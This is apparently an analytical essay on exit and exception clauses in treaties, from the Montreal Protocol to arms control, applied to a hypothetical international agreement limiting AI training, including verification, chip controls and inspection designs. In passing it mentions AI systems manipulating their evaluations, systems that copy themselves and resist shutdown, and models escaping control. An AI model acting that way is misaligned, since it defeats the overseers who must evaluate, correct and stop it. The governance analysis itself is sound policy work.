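Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the members collectively decide whether to grant an exemption, rather than the state that wants it. Developed countries had to stop producing halons, used to put out fires, by 1994, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and sprays, by 1996. A government that still needed some could nominate an *essential use*. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety or "critical for the functioning of society", and that no feasible substitute existed. A panel of technical experts reviewed each nomination, and the members then approved a quantity for a limited period.

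The Montreal Protocol gave security uses no special treatment. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks, aircraft and ships, where a fire can kill a crew in seconds. In 1993 the treaty's members still decided that developed countries needed no new halon production for 1994, because existing and recycled stocks were sufficient. The US military built up a reserve for its critical equipment. Russia got exemptions for its space industry, which used a CFC as a solvent, but the approved quantity fell from about 140 tonnes for 2008 to 75 tonnes for 2015 as the industry found substitutes. Most of the other CFC exemptions were for asthma inhalers, and those also ended once manufacturers had changed the propellant.

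Developed countries had to end ordinary use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but they could nominate *critical uses* if losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt a market. This is an economic test, and American strawberry and tomato growers pressed their government to use it. The members couldn't agree on the American request at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to call an extraordinary one. They eventually approved 9,553 tonnes for the United States for 2005, about 37% of what it had used in 1991.

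The approved American quantity then fell to 5,356 tonnes for 2008, 1,023 for 2012 and 235 for 2016, the last year the United States had an exemption. It fell even though a US appeals court held in 2006 that the members' decisions on critical uses were not law that American courts could enforce. Governments had to reapply for each period, explain what they had done to find substitutes, and face other countries whose farmers had already switched.

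The same treaty also lets governments use unlimited methyl bromide to fumigate goods for quarantine and before shipment, and they decide for themselves what qualifies. Worldwide, this use has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year, while the approved critical uses have almost disappeared. Quarantine use may be harder to give up, because importing countries often require fumigation. But no government has had to justify its quantity to the others, so governments have had less reason to look for alternatives.

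### Duties that nobody may suspend

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on those rights, lets a state suspend some duties in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency, limit its measures to what the situation strictly requires, and immediately tell the other members which duties it is suspending and why. It may never suspend seven of the treaty's articles, including those that protect the right to life and ban torture and slavery.

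Uruguay's military government tested the first part in the late 1970s. It had banned many politicians from political life for 15 years, and told the UN only that everyone knew about the country's emergency. In 1981 the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the covenant, found that a state can't escape its duties just by mentioning exceptional circumstances. Uruguay had given no detailed account of the emergency, and the committee could not see why saving the nation required such long bans. The committee's findings are not strictly binding, and the bans continued until the military began to give up power.

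When a treaty bans an act without exceptions, governments tend to argue about what counts as that act rather than claim an exception. After 2001 the United States didn't claim an emergency right to torture prisoners. Government lawyers instead wrote a 2002 memorandum that defined torture so narrowly that harsh interrogations fell outside it. The government withdrew the memorandum in 2004 after it became public. Arguing over definitions is some improvement because outsiders can test a definition against particular acts, but only if they learn what those acts were.

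The covenant also has no withdrawal clause. Finke quotes the general rule that a state may leave such a treaty only if its members intended to allow withdrawal or its nature implies a right to withdraw. North Korea tried to leave the covenant in August 1997, after UN experts criticised its record. The UN Secretary-General replied that the country would need every other member's consent, and in 2000 North Korea resumed reporting to the committee. The missing clause kept North Korea formally in the covenant but did not stop torture in its prison camps, which a UN inquiry documented in 2014.

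### What made exits rare

| Device | Who decides | Notice and reasons | Cost of using it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme-interests withdrawal | The state that leaves | Usually three to twelve months, with reasons | Loss of the treaty's benefits; no compensation | North Korea left after breaking its duties |
| Paragraph 14 | The state on the military use; the IAEA on reporting terms | Before inspections stop, with a promise not to make weapons | None fixed | Not used so far |
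| US additional protocol exclusion | The United States | None | None | Abuse would be hard to see |
| Managed access | The inspected state, within limits | During the inspection, with a duty to offer other evidence | Continuing suspicion | Untested in a real challenge inspection |
| US law on refusing inspections | The president | A finding of a possible threat | Breach of the convention | Apparently not used |
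| Essential and critical uses | The other members | In advance, with technical evidence | Repeated review and a capped quantity | Large early requests, then a steep fall |
| Emergency suspension with a fixed core | The state, subject to a committee's view | Immediate notice, with reasons | Criticism | Vague emergencies; narrow definitions of torture |

The Montreal Protocol has the best record, but its approval procedure is only part of the reason. The members could refuse exemptions because substitutes existed or were in development, so a refusal seldom left a country without fire protection or medicine. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them, including the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which reduced the benefit of not joining.

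Breaches of the Montreal Protocol can be detected in the atmosphere, so a government cannot hide the emissions by declaring a factory a military secret. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again by 2019. The violators needed no exemption because they broke the rules in secret, and it took about six years to expose them.

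Similar conditions help explain why nearly every other state has stayed in the NPT. Some countries relied on an alliance instead of building the bomb. In 2003, du Preez and Potter expected Japan and South Korea to stay in despite North Korea's exit, because the United States protected them with its nuclear weapons, and so far both have. Enrichment plants and reactors are also large and fairly few, which makes them hard to hide, though Iran and North Korea both hid some of their work for years.

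An agreement to limit advanced AI would have only some of these advantages. A handful of companies make the best chips, and satellites can detect large data centres, though not what they are computing. But a government that believes its security depends on a more capable model has no obvious substitute for one. Other states could refuse it an exemption, as they refused armies new halon, only if they could offer something that met the same need.

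## Exit terms for a future AI agreement

No group of states has negotiated binding limits on how capable AI models may become, so exit terms for such an agreement exist only in researchers' drafts. Finke observes that the mechanism for loosening or ending an AI agreement "has received little attention", because the first proposals focused on the limits themselves. Researchers who have drafted exit terms disagree on basic points, such as whether a departing state should give four or twelve months' notice.

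### What drafters have proposed

The strictest terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual formula in arms control, but would have to give 12 months' notice.

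During those 12 months, the departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. It would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Under this draft, a state could leave the agreement without escaping its limits, whereas a state that left the NPT could keep its reactors and its knowledge. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such terms. A government that thinks its supreme interests are in danger is also unlikely to dismantle its data centres. The requirement would probably serve mainly to warn other states, because a state that gave notice but kept its chips would reveal that it meant to escape the limits.

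The draft also lets a member take *protective actions* if it has credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member may sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the coalition's executive council reviews the action. A related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a nearly identical Article XII, under which the council also reports to a conference of all the members.

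Protective action is a kind of security exception, and it is close to self-judging when used, since the acting state decides whether its evidence is credible. But unlike the exceptions in trade law, it allows a state that thinks its rival is secretly training a forbidden model only to stop the rival, not to train a forbidden model of its own.

Finke recommends much looser terms. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, but the terms include no exception that would let it exceed the limit and remain a member.

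The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead. This reasoning applies less well to members, because the United States and China already have large data centres, and either could prepare a training run during its notice period and start it on the day the period ended.

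Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But the naval treaty let states leave after a minimum term of about 14 years, so it is better evidence for a minimum term than for having no exit. Omitting the clause would also not rule out withdrawal entirely, because Finke thinks the rise of a capable outsider might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under general treaty law.

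The two drafts set different notice periods because they address different dangers. Scher and colleagues want time to dismantle a departing state's equipment, and Finke wants members to be able to react to a newcomer. A major power would probably prefer Finke's terms. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If China kept improving its models in secret while the United States made no progress during a 12-month notice period, the United States would end up about five months behind, whereas after a four-month period it would still be about three months ahead.

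*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development. That power would have little effect if a government could override it for models built for its own armed forces. The review also describes several proposals for a joint international laboratory, which would be the only place where anyone could train models above a certain size. Such a laboratory might give a state seeking an exemption a substitute for a more capable model of its own. The substitute would work better for medicine than for defence, because no member could count on using a shared model against another.

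### A closed list, with reasons and notice

An agreement could limit exceptions to a closed list of circumstances. The list might include a proven breach by another member, a training run above the limit by an outsider, and an armed attack on the state claiming the exception. It would exclude the general complaint that a rival was catching up, which is how states usually bring competitiveness into a security claim.

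States would try to stretch whatever grounds were on the list, as the United States did when it presented a worldwide glut of steel as an emergency in international relations. Measurable events are harder to stretch. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests some that could trigger a slowdown, including unusual increases in computing and more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations. Negotiators could define the grounds for an exception in similar terms. But a state might cause the event it needed. Finke raises this problem for terms that depend on AI accidents, which somebody could cause on purpose. The list should therefore bar a state from relying on an event it helped to cause. Article XXI, as the 2019 panel read it, contains no such bar.

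Major powers would probably accept a list of grounds for exit that included breaches by their rivals, but they would also want an entry for unforeseen threats, which could be so broad that it made the others redundant. Revising the list often would reduce the need for such an entry. Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions that states should review limits on training at least once a year, or even every couple of months, and they could review the list at the same meetings.

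The state should also have to give *notice and reasons* before it acts, naming the limit it intends to exceed, by how much, for how long and on which ground. This would stop a government from training first and finding a security reason later, and a rule that late notice forfeits the exception would help enforce it. A government could still give reasons as vague as those Russia gave the WTO panel in 2019. Sometimes it would have an honest reason to be vague, such as protecting an informant. It could then state the ground publicly and show the evidence to a few cleared officials from other member states.

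Major powers could accept a notice requirement more easily than any of the other limits, since the United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The practical difficulty is deciding who would use it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that neither government has a mature system for managing frontier AI as a security technology, and that several agencies on each side share the work. If a notice went to the wrong ministry, a week's delay could do real damage. Scher and colleagues would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to explain itself.

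### An outside finding of fact

Most security claims about AI would combine a question of fact, such as whether a rival has trained a model above the limit, with a judgement about whether that makes it necessary to do the same. Governments insist on making that judgement themselves. An agreement could leave it to the state but allow use of the exception only after inspectors had confirmed the facts. This would block claims based on rumour or bad intelligence, as well as invented ones.

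It also avoids much of the American objection to WTO review, which is about who judges what is necessary. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, or estimate how many operations the chips have performed, without judging what a state needs. The United States accepted comparable inspections under New START.

The accused state could defeat the procedure by keeping inspectors out. Scher and colleagues' draft is weak here because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the executive council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. An AI agreement could go further and treat a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of the breach. A rival might then demand inspections to spy, but a yearly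 quota would limit this. Scher and colleagues suggest at most 20 for each country.

Inspectors can settle some facts much better than others. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that tests of AI models cannot certify that a system is safe. An exception that depended on whether a rival's model was dangerous would therefore lead to longer arguments among experts than one that depended on the size of a training run. Scholefield and colleagues also report that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. If so, Chinese and American institutes would each clear their own country's models, and neither government would give up a security claim on the other's word. Joint teams would be slower to set up, but both governments would find their results easier to believe.

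### A price and an end date

*Automatic rebalancing* would let other members withdraw equivalent benefits at once, which would discourage weak claims without anyone having to judge them. Members could not respond by abandoning their own restraint, because answering one oversized training run with another would add to the danger.

Members would have to withhold something else from a state that used the exception. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for countries to restrict trade in AI products with states that fail an international certification, and members could apply the same restrictions here. China and the United States could also use their controls on critical minerals and chips, as they did against each other in 2025. A state could reduce the effect of these restrictions by stockpiling what it expected to lose. Compensation that went only to the state's rival would also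 miss countries outside the dispute, which a model that escaped control could harm.

The Biden administration, at least, was open to some form of rebalancing in trade. The United States might accept it for AI while American companies supply most of the best chips, because China would then have more to lose. That would give China a reason to refuse, and it might agree only to compensation fixed in money or in something else that both sides value equally.

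To keep a temporary emergency from becoming permanent, an agreement could also make each use of the exception expire, for example after 90 days, unless the state presented new evidence. Governments would get round this by renewing, as France has done with its order to store communications data. They would have little reason to oppose an expiry date if they controlled the renewals, but much more if other members had to approve them.

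Expiry works badly for training limits because a state could do most of what it wanted within the 90 days. Even if it then deleted the model it had trained under supervision, inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy existed. Expiry is much more useful for duties such as admitting inspectors or reporting accidents.

### A core without exceptions

Some duties could have no exceptions. Natural candidates are bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on releasing systems that can copy themselves and resist being shut down. Several proposals also include an absolute limit on training. Scholefield and colleagues describe one that would forbid any training run above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and another that would forbid development at an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safeguards exist.

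Such a core is meant to rule out security claims where a mistake could not be undone. Governments would respond mainly by arguing over definitions, as the United States did over torture, and "human control" of a launch can be defined in many ways. A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret but goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run one twenty-seventh the size of the original limit could produce a model as capable as one trained at the limit on the first day. The limit would therefore have to fall over time, and each reduction would need a new negotiation.

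Major powers are likely to accept core obligations that they would gain little by breaking. Wagman argues that Washington and Beijing "need agreement on catastrophe," not shared values. Neither benefits from losing control of its own systems. They would be much more reluctant to include limits on the size of their best models in the core, since they are competing over that. The core would also have to bind a state during its notice period, or the state could suspend its core obligations by giving notice.

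### Making breaches visible

All these limits depend on other states noticing when someone exceeds them. Data centres are easy to see, which is why War on the Rocks, a defence website, calls computing "moderately transparent". But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for millions of customers.

People could do much of the checking. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI laboratories, and argues that this would be enough to verify limits without waiting years for better technology. Martin and Kelly are similarly confident about outside audits. But inspectors in known laboratories would not see a secret one. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose putting every cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities.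 They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes mechanisms that report where a chip is, stop it from working without a current licence, or prevent it from joining a large cluster. If a licence needed the approval of several countries, the others could shut down a departing state's chips by declining to renew it. Scher and colleagues mention this option, along with switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. They caution that today's chip technology probably has weaknesses an owner could exploit, so inspectors would have to be on site at first.

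Mutual switches would be the most effective limit on exits and the hardest for governments to accept. Armed forces increasingly rely on data centres, and a government that installed a switch would let its rival turn some of them off in a war. Admitting inspectors would be a smaller concession, but still a large one for the United States, which in June 2026 barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods there if inspectors could still rule out forbidden training. If governments kept weakening those methods in negotiations, the agreement would eventually contain something like the AI Act's exclusion for defence.

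Verification has to come before strict exit terms. A state that can't tell whether its rival is complying has good reason to want a short notice period and a broad exception, because otherwise it may be bound by an agreement its rival is breaking. As inspections improve, it can accept stricter terms at less risk. A treaty could, for instance, lengthen the notice period from four months to twelve once inspectors had worked in both countries for two years.

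### One accusation under three designs

Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit the size of the AI models they train. Satellite images and an intercepted message convince A's intelligence service that B is secretly training a model above the limit, in a data centre that B says it uses for weather forecasting. A claims the right to train a model of the same size. A may be right about B, it may be mistaken, or it may have wanted a larger model all along and be using the accusation as an excuse.

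Under a **fully self-judging** clause, A announces that its essential security is at stake and starts training. If B is innocent, it sees A exceed the limit because of a false accusation and can invoke the same clause. Soon both are training larger models, and nobody has found out what was in the data centre.

False alarms could easily be as common as true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that B cheats in one year out of ten, and that A's intelligence service detects four cheats out of five but also raises a false alarm in one honest year out of ten. Over 100 years, A would get eight true alarms and nine false ones. A government that sincerely acted on every alarm would be wrong more than half the time, and a tribunal that asked only whether the government was sincere would approve all its claims.

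Under a **reviewed** clause, A may prepare a training run but not start it until inspectors have reported. On Scher and colleagues' timetable, B has five days to explain, and inspectors get in within 24 hours of the council's decision to send them. If that decision takes two days and the inspection takes ten, A has its answer in about 18 days. A large training run takes months, so even if B is cheating, this delay is unlikely to lose A the race. If inspectors are right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent of those of A's intelligence service, they will confirm about seven of the eight true alarms and one of the nine false ones.

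Once a breach by B is confirmed, B should first have to stop. A should gain the right to match B only if B refuses, because a second oversized model would not make the first one safer. Scher and colleagues would instead let A escalate from sanctions to sabotage and finally to force. That might deter a small country, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

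Under a clause that is **priced without review**, A may start at once if it pays. It might deposit a large sum with a neutral bank, which would return the money if B's breach later came to light and otherwise give it to B. A does not have to reveal its informant, and it has a reason to check its intelligence before acting. But a government that only wants an excuse will go ahead if it values the larger model more than the deposit.

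| What is really happening | Fully self-judging | Reviewed | Priced without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is cheating | Both train above the limit | Inspectors usually expose B, which must stop | Both train above the limit; A may get its deposit back |
| A is mistaken | A trains, and B may follow | Inspectors usually clear B, and neither trains | A trains and loses its deposit |
| A wants an excuse | A trains, and B may follow | A's claim usually fails | A trains if the model is worth more to it than the deposit |

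For training limits, review is the best of the three designs because it is the only one likely to stop a false accusation from leading to a dangerous model. Review depends on inspectors getting access, and without that it would soon turn into one of the other two. Pricing suits smaller duties better, such as an inspection that a state wants to postpone because of a sensitive military exercise.

### Would strict terms keep the major powers out?

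An agreement with excellent exit terms is useless if the United States or China won't join it. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification when weighing how an agreement should end, and warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break its promises. If Salib is right that China will not accept permanent second place, it will not sign a limit that is very hard to leave while it is behind. Some Americans, such as Dodge and Hochberg, would reject even generous exit terms.

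Loose exit terms can attract more members, but they also make membership less valuable. If each side expects the other to leave at the first opportunity, both will keep preparing to race. Scher and colleagues suggest building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and exit terms could tighten in the same way. In the first stage, states would promise only to exchange information and admit some inspectors, so an easy exit would do limited damage. They would accept stricter exit terms when they accepted actual limits. The risk is that they would stop after the first stage, as the AI summits have so far.

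Time is also short. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) calls for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally, but staged agreements usually take years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and each to verify that the others had stopped. It doubts that they could do this. If they cannot, negotiators may have to choose between a quick agreement with poor exit terms and a good one that arrives too late. The quick agreement would be easier to defend if it expired within a year or two, so that states had to renegotiate the terms once inspections had begun.

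### A state that thinks its survival is at stake

Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They are right about the extreme case. A government that expected a rival's model to destroy it within months would not wait 18 days for inspectors or worry about losing a deposit.

Most security claims are much less serious than that. Sweden's survival did not depend on shoe quotas, and the United States could have lived without its tariffs on Norwegian steel. Exit terms can deter such claims, because the government can weigh what it would gain by leaving against the consequences the terms impose. They can also prevent some extreme cases. Faulty intelligence may lead a government to believe that its survival is at stake, and inspectors could correct the mistake before it acted.

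AI makes it harder to separate ordinary claims from extreme ones. Some leaders already talk as if the AI contest were about survival, and a government that believes winning in AI means winning overall could sincerely describe any month's delay as a threat to its survival. Inspections could show such a government that its rival was keeping to the limit, but they would not remove its wish to get ahead. It would probably accept strict exit terms only if it also believed that its own unrestrained models could destroy it.
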